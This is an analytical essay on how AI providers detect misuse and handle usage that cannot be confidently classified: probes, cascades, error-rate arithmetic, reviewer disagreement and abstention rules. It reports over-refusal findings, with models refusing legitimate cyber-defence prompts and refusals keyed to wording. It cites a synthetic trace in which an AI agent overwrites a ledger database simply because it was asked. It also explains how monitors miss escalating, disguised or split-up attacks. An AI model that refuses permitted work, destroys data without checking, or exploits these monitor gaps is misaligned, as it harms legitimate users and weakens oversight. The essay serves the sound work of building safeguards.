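# How AI providers should handle usage they cannot classify

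## How providers monitor usage and why some of it stays unclassified

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let the public use large language models under usage policies, which set out what customers may do. Use that breaks the policy is misuse, whether or not anyone detects it. The companies look for misuse mainly with automated systems, because there is too much usage for people to read. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), an overview of the company's defences, describes detection systems that process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Much of this usage is easy to classify. A request to fix a spreadsheet formula is permitted, and a request to write ransomware is misuse. But a security tester hired by a bank to break into its network sends much the same messages as a thief with the same target. The systems often cannot confidently label usage like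 this, and the usage they cannot label is the unclassified share.

How much usage stays unclassified, and what a provider can reasonably do about it, depends on how the monitoring works and how often it errs. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 overview of current practice, lists monitoring as one of five safeguards, alongside filtering the training data, further training the model, controlling access, and evaluating the model before release. In practice, monitoring overlaps with several of the other safeguards, and a single conversation can pass through four layers.

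### From refusal to human review

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) includes excerpts from a synthetic conversation in which a user tells an AI agent that a "billing offboarding run" is resuming. The user asks the agent to check which machines it can reach and list what they are about to wipe. After the agent does so, the user asks for a "sanitization pass", which means overwriting a ledger database with random bytes so that nobody can recover the contents. Either an administrator retiring an old system or an intruder destroying a company's books might send these messages.

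The first layer is the model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. According to Anthropic, for instance, Claude learns to decline help with harmful illegal activity and to recognise attempts to produce malicious code. Such training fails often enough that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives its weakness as the reason for studying monitors. It also fails in the offboarding conversation, where the agent notes in its written reasoning that the user explicitly asked for the deletion, and then issues the command.

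Providers also run classifiers during conversations. These are automated systems that score a request, an answer or a whole conversation for likely misuse. Anthropic builds its classifiers from versions of Claude and runs several at once, each to detect one kind of harm. When a classifier flags a message, the company can add instructions to the model's prompt that steer the answer away from harm or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. It can also warn users or close their accounts over patterns of violations. Some systems check both inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, for example, describes one check on everything that goes into the company's image generator and another on the finished picture before the user sees it.

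Classifiers of this kind take text as input. An activation probe is a small classifier that instead takes a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each token. Since the model computes them anyway, the probe adds little computation. In the offboarding conversation, the probe that Alfano and colleagues built raises an alert on the user's request and again on the agent's reasoning and command, while a text monitor running on Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, raises none.

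A third layer analyses stored conversations afterwards. Using a technique it calls hierarchical summarization, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to find conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate. Its threat-intelligence staff also compare account activity with normal patterns and follow hacker forums. For the offboarding user, this layer could show whether the same account had spent the week on routine upkeep or on scanning strangers' servers, which the messages alone don't show. But this layer needs records, and some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps neither prompts nor answers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened a public beta in November 2026 to help such customers find misuse spread over many requests, with the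 conversation data staying in the customer's own cloud.

Human review comes last. An older Anthropic policy page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes using human reviewers to decide edge cases and audit the automated systems. Online platforms work in a similar order. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how platforms detect abuse, describes small, fast models that screen everything, large language models that handle the grey-area cases, and human reviewers after that.

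Providers do not run every monitoring tool on every conversation. OpenAI now monitors its models across "most" internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a November 2026 news report. Anthropic and the US government developed a classifier for nuclear-weapons conversations, which runs on a percentage of Claude traffic, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. Some usage therefore has no label from a given classifier because that classifier never scored it.

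### What a flag is worth

A classifier's score becomes a decision only when the provider picks a threshold, the score at which some action follows. Four quantities then describe how well the decision works:

- Recall is the fraction of misuse that the classifier flags.
- The false-positive rate is the fraction of permitted use that it flags.
- Prevalence is the fraction of all usage that is misuse.
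- Precision is the fraction of flags that are correct.

Recall and the false-positive rate come from testing the classifier on examples of known type. Precision depends on prevalence as well, and here intuition tends to go wrong. Take a provider with 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is misuse, and a classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. (The figures are invented, though a real detector discussed below comes very close to the last two.)

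| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Permitted use | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 100,790 | 9,899,210 | 10,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 100,790 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.8%. In general

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)),

and when prevalence is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. The classifier has still done real work, since a flagged conversation is about 80 times as likely to be misuse as one picked at random. But 80 times a very small number is a small number: 1 in 126. A provider that closed an account at every flag would be wrong 125 times for each time it was right, and reading every flagged conversation at five minutes apiece would occupy about a thousand full-time reviewers. On the flag alone, then, the provider cannot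 confidently call any of these 100,790 conversations misuse. It can hardly call them clean either.

Misuse is rarer among the conversations without a flag, at about 1 in 49,500, compared with 1 in 10,000 overall. That may be good enough for spam, but not for help with a biological weapon, because 200 misses a day is 73,000 a year and one might be enough to do great harm. There is also some reason to doubt the 80% recall, since it comes from tests on misuse that somebody already knew how to recognise.

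For even half its flags to be correct at the same recall, the provider would need a false-positive rate of 0.008%, or one false flag in 12,500 permitted conversations. Raising the threshold cuts false flags, but it also cuts recall. Alfano and colleagues measured this tradeoff on whole sessions, using the probe from the offboarding example. A strict setting gave a recall of 80.2% and a false-positive rate of 0.98%, while a looser one gave 94.1% and 5.44%. Applied to the example, the looser setting reduces misses from 198 to 59 a day but raises false flags from about 98,000 to about 544,000, which is some 3,200 additional false flags for each additional catch. A provider may deliberately accept this as a safety margin where the harm is grave enough. It cannot reduce both errors at once by moving the threshold; that takes a better classifier or other evidence about the user.

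Even a classifier with no false positives in testing could produce many at scale. The nuclear classifier identified 94.8% of the harmful queries in its test and flagged nothing harmless, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). However, the test exchanges were synthetic, and the same report notes that it can be hard to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to build a bomb. Sample size also matters. In one of the tests by Alfano and colleagues, a text classifier flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but the statistical upper limit on its false-positive rate was still 0.12%, which would allow 12,000 false flags a day at the scale of the example.

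### What current detectors achieve

Much recent work aims to reduce the compute detectors need so that providers can run them on all usage. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the monitored model's activations, matched a separate classifier 2% of that model's size while adding almost no computation. Anthropic then built probes into a cascade, in which a first stage that uses little compute selects what a more compute-intensive second stage examines. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this cut the computing overhead more than fortyfold compared with a classifier that reads the full exchange. Over 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak, i.e. one method that reliably draws detailed answers to all of the test's questions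 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is a strong result about determined attackers in a narrow domain, but it doesn't show much about how many ordinary conversations the cascade leaves in doubt.

Google's work on Gemini is more informative here because its test separates easy traffic from hard. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since superseded. They chose cyberattacks partly because harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones. Their harmless test data included ordinary coding prompts, security questions that only look like attacks, and long conversations about security that never turn malicious. The attacks included plain requests, conversations that escalate over several turns, requests buried in very long prompts, and requests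 that another model had disguised as stories.

The researchers set the threshold by weighting each type of error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a security question. The probe selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of the ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of the harmless security questions and 11.5% of the harmless security conversations. It missed 8.6% of the plain attacks, 26% of the escalating ones and 42% of those disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a text classifier, missed fewer of the escalating and disguised attacks (14% and 21%) but flagged more of the harmless security questions (14%). Neither was good at both catching attacks and letting harmless security questions through. The errors were concentrated where permitted use and misuse look alike, so an average over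 all traffic, most of which is easy to classify, would hide them.

A probe's design also greatly affects how many attacks it misses. A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks buried in long prompts, because a few harmful lines barely change the average across hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe uses the highest score over short windows of text instead, and missed 3%.

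Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a larger language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if it scores below the lower threshold and as an attack if it scores above the upper one, and sends anything in between to the larger model. Sending about 8% of test cases to that model gave a lower error than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. This 8% is probably the closest published figure to a measured share of unclassified usage. It is a poor guide to live traffic, however, because attacks and security questions make up a much larger share of the test set than of what Gemini's users send. The larger model must also answer yes or no, so the cascade labels every case, including those that remain doubtful. Both Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use cascades that start with a probe, according to the research digest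 *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*.

The best recent figure for a probe on its own comes from Alfano and colleagues at the AI developer Reflection AI. They trained their probe on the activations of Beam, the company's language model, and tested it on 6,282 traces. A trace is the full record of an agent's session, including its messages, reasoning and commands. An automated judge had split each trace into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk harmful or harmless. The researchers set every detector's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5%, or at most 1%, of harmless traces in a separate validation set.

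| Result on the test set | Probe | Kimi K3 text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged, 5% setting | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful chunks caught, 1% setting | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged, 1% setting | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful traces caught, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless traces flagged, 5% setting | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The headline comparison, 93.1% against 72.7%, measures success at finding the harmful part of a session, which is useful to a provider that wants to interrupt one command and let the rest of the work continue. The gap nearly closes at the 5% setting when the task is only to detect whether a session contains any misuse. The comparison also used a general-purpose model as the text monitor, with no special training for the task and a single call per chunk. On isolated requests rather than long sessions,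 the text classifiers did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

The probe raised false flags much less often on ordinary work than on the test set. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions at the looser setting and 0.09% at the stricter one. If a detector kept both the 0.09% rate and its 80% recall across all traffic, which is a generous assumption, the worked example would produce about 9,000 false flags a day. Precision would improve tenfold, but only to about 8%, or eleven false flags for every correct one.

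My main hesitation about the 93.1% concerns the labels.

The judge labeled a chunk only when every line of its reasoning led to the same answer, and the researchers left the other chunks out of both the training score and the test. They do not report how many they left out. The result therefore excludes the chunks that most resemble the usage a provider cannot classify. The remaining labels also contain errors. When the researchers manually checked chunks in harmful traces that the judge had labeled harmless but the probe had flagged, many appeared to be harmful, so some of the false positives in the table may be the judge's mistakes.

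Providers update their models often, and this can make even a well-tested threshold unreliable, because a probe reads the activations of one particular model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) shows that routine updates can shift the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold while the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. Checking only the ranking therefore misses most of these failures, but remeasuring the false-positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts detects most of them. In the worked example, doubling that rate would add 100,000 flags a day even if users' behavior stayed the same.

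### What providers disclose

No provider appears to publish what share of its usage it cannot classify. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), for example, describes the company's free classifier for outside developers, which returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. For each category, the document reports one measure of quality, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The values range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, with 0.747 for advice on illicit acts. They come from test sets available in September 2024 and do not carry over to live traffic, because precision depends on how common each kind of harm is in the data. The document does not report error rates in use or the number of cases near the threshold.

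The missing figure for unclassified usage depends partly on how much confidence a provider requires before it accepts a label. A company that runs a two-threshold cascade has already made one such decision by setting its thresholds. It could report how many conversations fall between them each day, and how many of those the second stage classifies with confidence, without revealing the thresholds.

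## Five reasons a request cannot be classified

A provider that did publish how many conversations it cannot classify would still be adding up cases that need different remedies. Proof of permission might settle a request to break into a company's server, but it would do nothing for two reviewers who disagree about whether a cruel joke counts as harassment. Unclassified usage comes in five kinds:

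- Ambiguous usage fits both a harmful and a harmless purpose, and the text does not show which one the user has.
- Unfamiliar usage resembles nothing in the classifier's training data.
- Scattered usage does harm only as a whole, while each request in it looks minor.
- Unseen usage leaves the provider nothing to judge, because the provider did not keep the conversation or cannot read it.
- Contested usage falls where the policy is unclear, so trained reviewers disagree even when they have the same facts.

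A conversation can belong to more than one kind.

### When the text fits two purposes

Cybersecurity has the clearest examples of ambiguous requests. Even a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws could come from a developer who wants to fix them or an intruder who wants to exploit them. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that the request alone does not reliably reveal the requester's intent.

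A user's claim to be authorised is weak evidence unless something outside the conversation supports it, because an attacker can type "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) as easily as a defender can. Making the claim may not help legitimate users either. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate prompts that student teams wrote while protecting live systems from professional attackers in an American cyber-defence competition. Three models from 2024 refused or watered down 12.2% of the prompts overall, including 21.8% of those that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. Rewording those requests to leave out the mention of authorisation reduced the rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. Newer models may react differently.

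Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that AI agents cannot reliably check such claims. They propose that agents always refuse to attack certain targets, such as hospitals and power grids, and always help with practice servers. Everything else, which they say includes most current security work, depends on context.

Reviewers can at least agree that a request is ambiguous. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, collected 150 real questions from a security forum and labelled 50 of them ambiguous, meaning that they involve dual-use capabilities or unclear authorisation. Three experts accepted every question in the set after discussion. (The researchers chose equal numbers of benign, ambiguous and high-risk questions, so the 50 say nothing about how common ambiguity is.)

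### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, which helps to separate ambiguous usage from unfamiliar usage. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, so even someone who knows everything about a fair coin can only give each side a probability of one half before it lands. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance. Someone who speaks no Swahili may also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", but a dictionary would settle it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give both examples in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

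In monitoring, let x be everything the classifier receives about a request, and let p be the fraction of misuse among all the users who would send x. Even with the exact value of p, the classifier could do no better than give every such request the more common label, and it would still be wrong in a fraction min(p, 1 − p) of cases. Suppose that 3 in 10 people who would send the database-wiping messages from the offboarding conversation are intruders. Then p is 0.3, and the messages are ambiguous because more training examples will bring the classifier's estimate closer to 0.3 but never to 0 or 1. With an unfamiliar request, the true p may well be close to 0 or 1, but the classifier has too few similar examples to estimate it.

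The score often does not show the difference. A classifier's score of 0.5 can mean that half of such requests are misuse or that the classifier has no basis for an estimate. Similarly, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman show, a person who knows that a coin is fair and a person who knows nothing about its bias will both put the chance of heads at one half.

It seems to follow that more training data helps with unfamiliar usage but not with ambiguity. Anthropic ran something close to a test of this in 2026, when it launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Blocked queries were sent to a less capable model, Opus 5, which the company calls falling back. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's rules in detail and retrained the classifier on new data produced from them, which cut biology fallbacks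 by about 85% in its testing. Most of the reduction was in everyday health and educational questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, and the company plans to check who the user is for those requests.

The pattern matches what the claim predicts, but Anthropic changed the rules and narrowed its safety margin at the same time as it changed the data, so we can't tell how much the data contributed. Anthropic also chose to block both good and bad virology rather than use the new classifier to separate them.

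More data still helps somewhat with ambiguous requests, because it improves the estimate of p, and a provider would reasonably treat a request with p at 0.3 differently from one with p at 0.0003. Some requests also look ambiguous only because the classifier reads them superficially. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, found that refusals followed the wording of a request more than the biology in it. An agent might refuse routine work that contained a suspicious keyword and miss a hazard concealed in a protein structure file. Agents that could reason about the biological details sometimes found the hidden hazard. In such cases x already contained the deciding fact, and a more capable classifier could use it.

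Changing x does resolve true ambiguity. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes that overlap on one measurement can separate completely once the learner has a second, and they conclude that the two sorts of uncertainty depend on the information available. For the offboarding request, the second measurement could be a signed contract from the database's owner, which would split one group with p at 0.3 into two groups, one with p near 0 and the other with p near 1. However, a classifier with more inputs needs more data to learn from.

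Other researchers doubt that the distinction is valid. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the standard view contradicts itself. *Position* (2025) gives an example that amounts to a coin known to land either always heads or always tails, with no evidence of which. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under one definition, because the two remaining theories disagree completely, but almost zero under another, because only two theories remain. A provider can leave this dispute open and ask the more practical question of whether more labelled examples of the same kind would change the score or whether the decision needs a different kind of information.

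Labelled examples are the right remedy for unfamiliar usage, but providers can collect them only after noticing the new usage, which requires methods for detecting novelty. In the meantime, misusers may change or disguise their requests.

### Confident errors

A classifier can give unfamiliar usage a confident score. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier that labelled one image a typewriter keyboard with 83% confidence and another a stone wall with 88% confidence, and both labels were wrong. In monitoring, a mistake like this is a confident error. The request has a label, so it isn't counted as unclassified, and nothing about the label prompts anyone to check it.

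Such errors are common in small models. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. All six were overconfident, but they erred in different directions. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Classifiers built for moderation raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harm of types outside their documented coverage, as one would expect with unfamiliar usage. These are small open models, so the rates themselves probably do not apply to a large provider's systems.

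Hu also rescaled each general-purpose model's confidence to match how often the model was right. This cut the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any labels. If a provider did the same, some of its confident errors would become low-confidence ones. Its unclassified share would grow, which would be an improvement because it would accept fewer wrong labels.

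A classifier can also be confident for bad reasons. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tried several wordings of a request for credit card details, including one about a fictional character's card. The phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdicts of existing moderation models, and moving it within the sentence could reverse the verdict.

### Scattered and unseen usage

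With scattered usage, a provider can label every request correctly and still miss the misuse. Linder and colleagues describe how an attacker can divide a large operation into many requests that each contribute little to it. Their framework rates one prompt at a time, and for this reason they call it necessary but not sufficient. Reading each request more closely would not help, because the harm comes from the combination. *BioSecBench-Refusal* similarly states that harmful uses of AI agents in biology are unlikely to come from a single prompt. If so, a provider that judges requests only one at a time is weakest against some of the misuse it should worry about most.

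A provider cannot classify usage it does not see, so it has only the prevalence of misuse among similar customers to go on. The usual cause is zero data retention, but usage also goes unseen when a classifier runs on only a sample of traffic. Even with zero data retention, a classifier can score a message in real time before the provider discards it, but nobody can check that score later or connect the message to others. This makes misuse spread across several messages especially hard to find.

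### Why trained reviewers disagree

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 mostly political communities on Reddit, a discussion site that relies on volunteer moderators. About one action in seven (13.5%) belonged to a case in which moderators had made conflicting decisions. In many of these cases, people were correcting crude keyword bots. Bots appear in 46% of the disputed actions by one of the paper's counts and start at least 87% of the disputes by another. Disputes among people alone therefore account for between 1% and 7% of all actions.

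Raters also disagree when they work from written rules, mostly on cases near the boundary. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators used finished guidelines to label posts from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in the safe group but disagreed on 120 "near-moderated" posts and 163 moderated ones, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats.

Researchers often report agreement as Fleiss' kappa:

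kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.50 for hate speech across languages and countries. For adult content the average across languages was 0.71, and for scams only 0.25. The figure for scams looks worse than it is. Raters gave the same answer more than 97% of the time, but scams are so rare that chance alone would produce about 96% agreement. Misuse of AI models may be rarer still, so a provider that reported either number without the other would mislead its readers.

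These rates mix several causes. Alipour and colleagues found trolling, where a user's intent is hard to read, about twice as common among disputed cases as among undisputed ones. That is partly ambiguity, since the moderators might agree if they knew what the user meant. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three other causes, using 350 conversations with AI models that 123 people each rated for safety. Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written, when they were supposed to judge only the model's reply. Others objected when a model changed the subject instead of refusing, a point on which the policy was unclear. Values also differed between groups. For example, millennial raters were more likely than older ones to call a reply unsafe when the model responded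 to a flat-earth claim with friendly talk about nature. Of these three causes, only the unclear policy and the difference in values make usage contested, since better training for raters should fix the misunderstandings.

*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) supports treating ambiguity and disagreement separately. In the experiment, participants rated the toxicity of online comments. Extra context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% among the most ambiguous tenth of comments, while guidelines written after group discussion reduced disagreement by 11.2% among the most disputed tenth. Giving context for every comment raised disagreement by 3.5%. These effects are modest, but the increase suggests that providers should not expect more facts about the user to settle every case.

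Clearer rules make labeling more consistent. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators of Arabic Facebook posts agreed more when they applied Facebook's written standards (kappa of 0.522) than when they gave their own opinions (0.366). In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), Berlin and Swanda of Cisco, which sells AI security products, replaced one-paragraph definitions with long rulebooks that settle many edge cases. Disagreement between AI models fell by a factor of up to 57.

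People applied the same rulebooks less consistently than AI models did. For non-violent crime, three human raters disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three AI models disagreed on 84. The human raters disagreed on 43 per 1,000 for harassment and 23 for hate speech. Some of the human disagreement arose because raters put conversations under a neighbouring category instead of judging each category separately.

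Agreement of this sort shows that raters can apply a rule consistently, but the rule may still draw the line in the wrong place. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether one's categories are adequate, and treats it as a third kind of uncertainty alongside aleatoric and epistemic. Contested usage fits this third kind best. Someone at the provider has to decide where to draw the line, and until then the disputed cases are useful evidence of where the policy is unclear. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping such items in test sets for that purpose.

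### Which missing fact would settle the hard cases

Anthropic trains Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories of use: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. For each category, one can ask whether identity, authorisation, history or a clearer rule would settle a doubtful request.

Prohibited use includes writing ransomware, developing malware and tampering with logs. The company intends to block these requests whoever sends them, though it concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques, such as evading detection software. The rule makes classification easier because it doesn't depend on any facts about the user, but it will turn away some legitimate users.

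High-risk dual use covers penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exploit development. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Authorisation from the target's owner seems decisive, because a tester with a verified name and employer can still attack a company that never hired them. Anthropic expects to block this category until it has better ways to restrict access to users it knows are legitimate.

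For low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly reachable systems, the user's history is probably the most informative fact. A single scan is weak evidence of misuse, but login attempts after it make the evidence much stronger. Finding a software flaw counts as low-risk if other models or tools can already find it and as high-risk if they cannot, so the provider cannot classify the request without knowing what those products can do, and the answer will change as they improve.

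Benign use includes debugging, log analysis and taking malware apart to study it. Anthropic does not mean to block these uses, and regards such blocks as likely false positives caused by its safety margin. A more accurate classifier or a smaller margin would remove them.

Anthropic's biology examples are harder to classify because the laboratory work itself, and not just the wording of a request, fits a harmful purpose as well as a medical one. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

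Knowing who is asking would help with these requests, since a known vaccine laboratory is more likely to have a medical purpose than an anonymous account. But a pathogen, unlike a computer network, has no owner who can consent, so authorisation has to come from an institution or a government. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A scientist in such a programme could have a real name, a real employer and official approval. An account's history might show whether a project is heading towards a treatment, though perhaps only at a late stage. With all these facts, the provider would still have to decide how much risk a vaccine is worth. *BioSecBench-Refusal* describes this as a matter of human values and governance.

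The table sets out what could resolve each kind of unclassified usage, and a tempting remedy that would not.

| Kind | What is missing | Evidence that could resolve it | What would not resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | The user's purpose | Verified identity, authorisation from the target's owner, account history | More training examples of the same text, or the user's unsupported word |
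| Unfamiliar | Similar examples to learn from | Expert labels on new examples, then retraining | A different threshold on the old classifier |
| Scattered | The connection between requests | Account-level evidence, including from linked accounts | A closer reading of any one request |
| Unseen | The conversation | Records that the customer keeps and can check | A better text classifier with nothing to read |
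| Contested | A settled rule | A decision on the disputed point, with worked examples | More facts about the user |

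## When a classifier should decline to decide

Getting the missing evidence takes a reviewer's time, a user's patience or both, so a provider cannot seek it for every doubtful request. It needs a rule for when its classifier should label a request at once and when it should abstain. A classifier that abstains gives no label and passes the request to a person, a larger model or some other check. The theory of when to abstain is about half a century older than today's language models.

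### Chow's rule

Chow worked out the basic result in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In its simplest form, a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing, and abstaining costs a fixed amount c. If the likelier label has probability q, choosing it costs 1 − q on average, so the classifier should abstain whenever 1 − q is greater than c. With two labels, and with p as the probability that a request is misuse, the classifier should:

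- label the request misuse if p is above 1 − c;
- abstain if p is between c and 1 − c;
- label the request permitted if p is below c.

If c is more than one half, the middle range is empty and the classifier should never abstain. The classifier can follow the rule without knowing p exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8.

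Abstention has diminishing returns, because a classifier declines its most doubtful cases first. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of Chow's tradeoff between errors and abstentions equals the threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, the next case the classifier abstains on has a one in five chance of being an error, so preventing one mistake takes five more abstentions on average. At 0.01, it takes a hundred. Chow also showed that an engineer can calculate the error rate from the abstention rates, without labelled cases, but only if the classifier's probabilities are right.

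### When a miss costs more than a wrongful block

Charging the same for every error does not suit misuse, since helping an intruder wipe a company's ledger does far more damage than turning away an administrator. Let M be the harm of a miss, B the harm of a wrongful block and R the cost of a review, and assume for now that reviewers are always right. The expected costs are then:

- allow: p × M
- block: (1 − p) × B
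- review: R

Reviewing a request has a lower expected loss than allowing it when p is above R/M, and a lower expected loss than blocking it when p is below 1 − R/B. Suppose M is 1,000, B is 10 and R is 2, in arbitrary units since only the ratios matter. The provider should then allow requests with p below 0.002, block those with p above 0.8 and review everything between.

This band is very lopsided. A request with a 1% chance of being misuse belongs in it, even though few people would call that request uncertain, because the expected loss is 10 for letting it through and 2 for reviewing it.

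As reviews become more expensive, the two ends of the band move closer together. They meet when R/M = 1 − R/B, which gives R = MB/(M + B), or 10,000/1,010, about 9.9. At that value of R, the band contains only requests with p = 0.0099, for which allowing, blocking and reviewing all have the same expected loss.

| Cost of a review | Allow if p is below | Block if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.9 |
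| 2 | 0.002 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Somebody has to supply these costs, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that they are usually unknown in practice. They also differ between requests. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which the cost of abstaining varies from case to case, which would suit a provider that serves both programmers waiting for a response and jobs that run overnight.

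### Choosing an error rate instead

Selective classification does not require numerical penalties for mistakes. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) motivates it with the example of a self-driving car that must decide when to hand control to its driver, where the harm from mistakes is hard to quantify. A selective classifier combines an ordinary classifier with a rule for when to use it. Its coverage is the fraction of cases it decides, and its selective risk is its error rate on those cases. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the rule's threshold changes.

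*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out two ways to choose a point on the curve. A provider can set the highest error rate it will accept and then decide as many cases as possible. Or it can set the coverage, perhaps because its reviewers can handle only 1% of traffic, and then make the error rate as low as possible.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies a classifier that keeps every candidate rule consistent with its training examples and decides a new case only when all of those rules agree. If the true rule is among the candidates, the classifier never errs. With a finite list of candidates, the fraction of cases it declines shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With an infinite list, even one made up only of linear boundaries, some patterns of traffic force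 it to decline every case. The zero-error guarantee also assumes that each input has one correct label, so it does not cover ambiguous usage, where an administrator and an intruder send identical messages.

Geifman and El-Yaniv accept a small error rate and guarantee, with high probability, that the classifier stays within it. Their method ranks labelled cases by the classifier's confidence, then searches for a confidence threshold that keeps a statistical upper bound on the error rate below the target. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that mislabelled about 6.5% of the images. With a target of 1%, guaranteed with 99.9% probability, the network still decided 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it decided 96%.

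However, a single error rate is a poor target when misuse is rare. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations a day, 1 in 10,000 is misuse, so a classifier that labelled everything permitted would have an error rate of 0.01% at full coverage and would catch nothing. The provider needs one limit on misuse among the requests it allows and another on permitted use among the requests it blocks.

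The provider also needs labelled cases to show that it meets those limits, and how many depends mostly on how close the classifier's true error rate is to the target. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many are needed to certify 90% precision with at most a 5% chance of certifying wrongly. If the true error rate is 5%, the provider needs 179 labelled decisions for an 80% chance of passing. Certifying fifty categories of use at once takes 450 for each, or 13,407 for each if the true error rate is 9%, which still meets the target. The limit on allowed requests would have to be much stricter than 90% precision. At the costs above, a provider might want to show with 95% confidence that misuse makes up less than 0.2% of what it allows, which takes about 1,500 labelled cases even if none of them is misuse.

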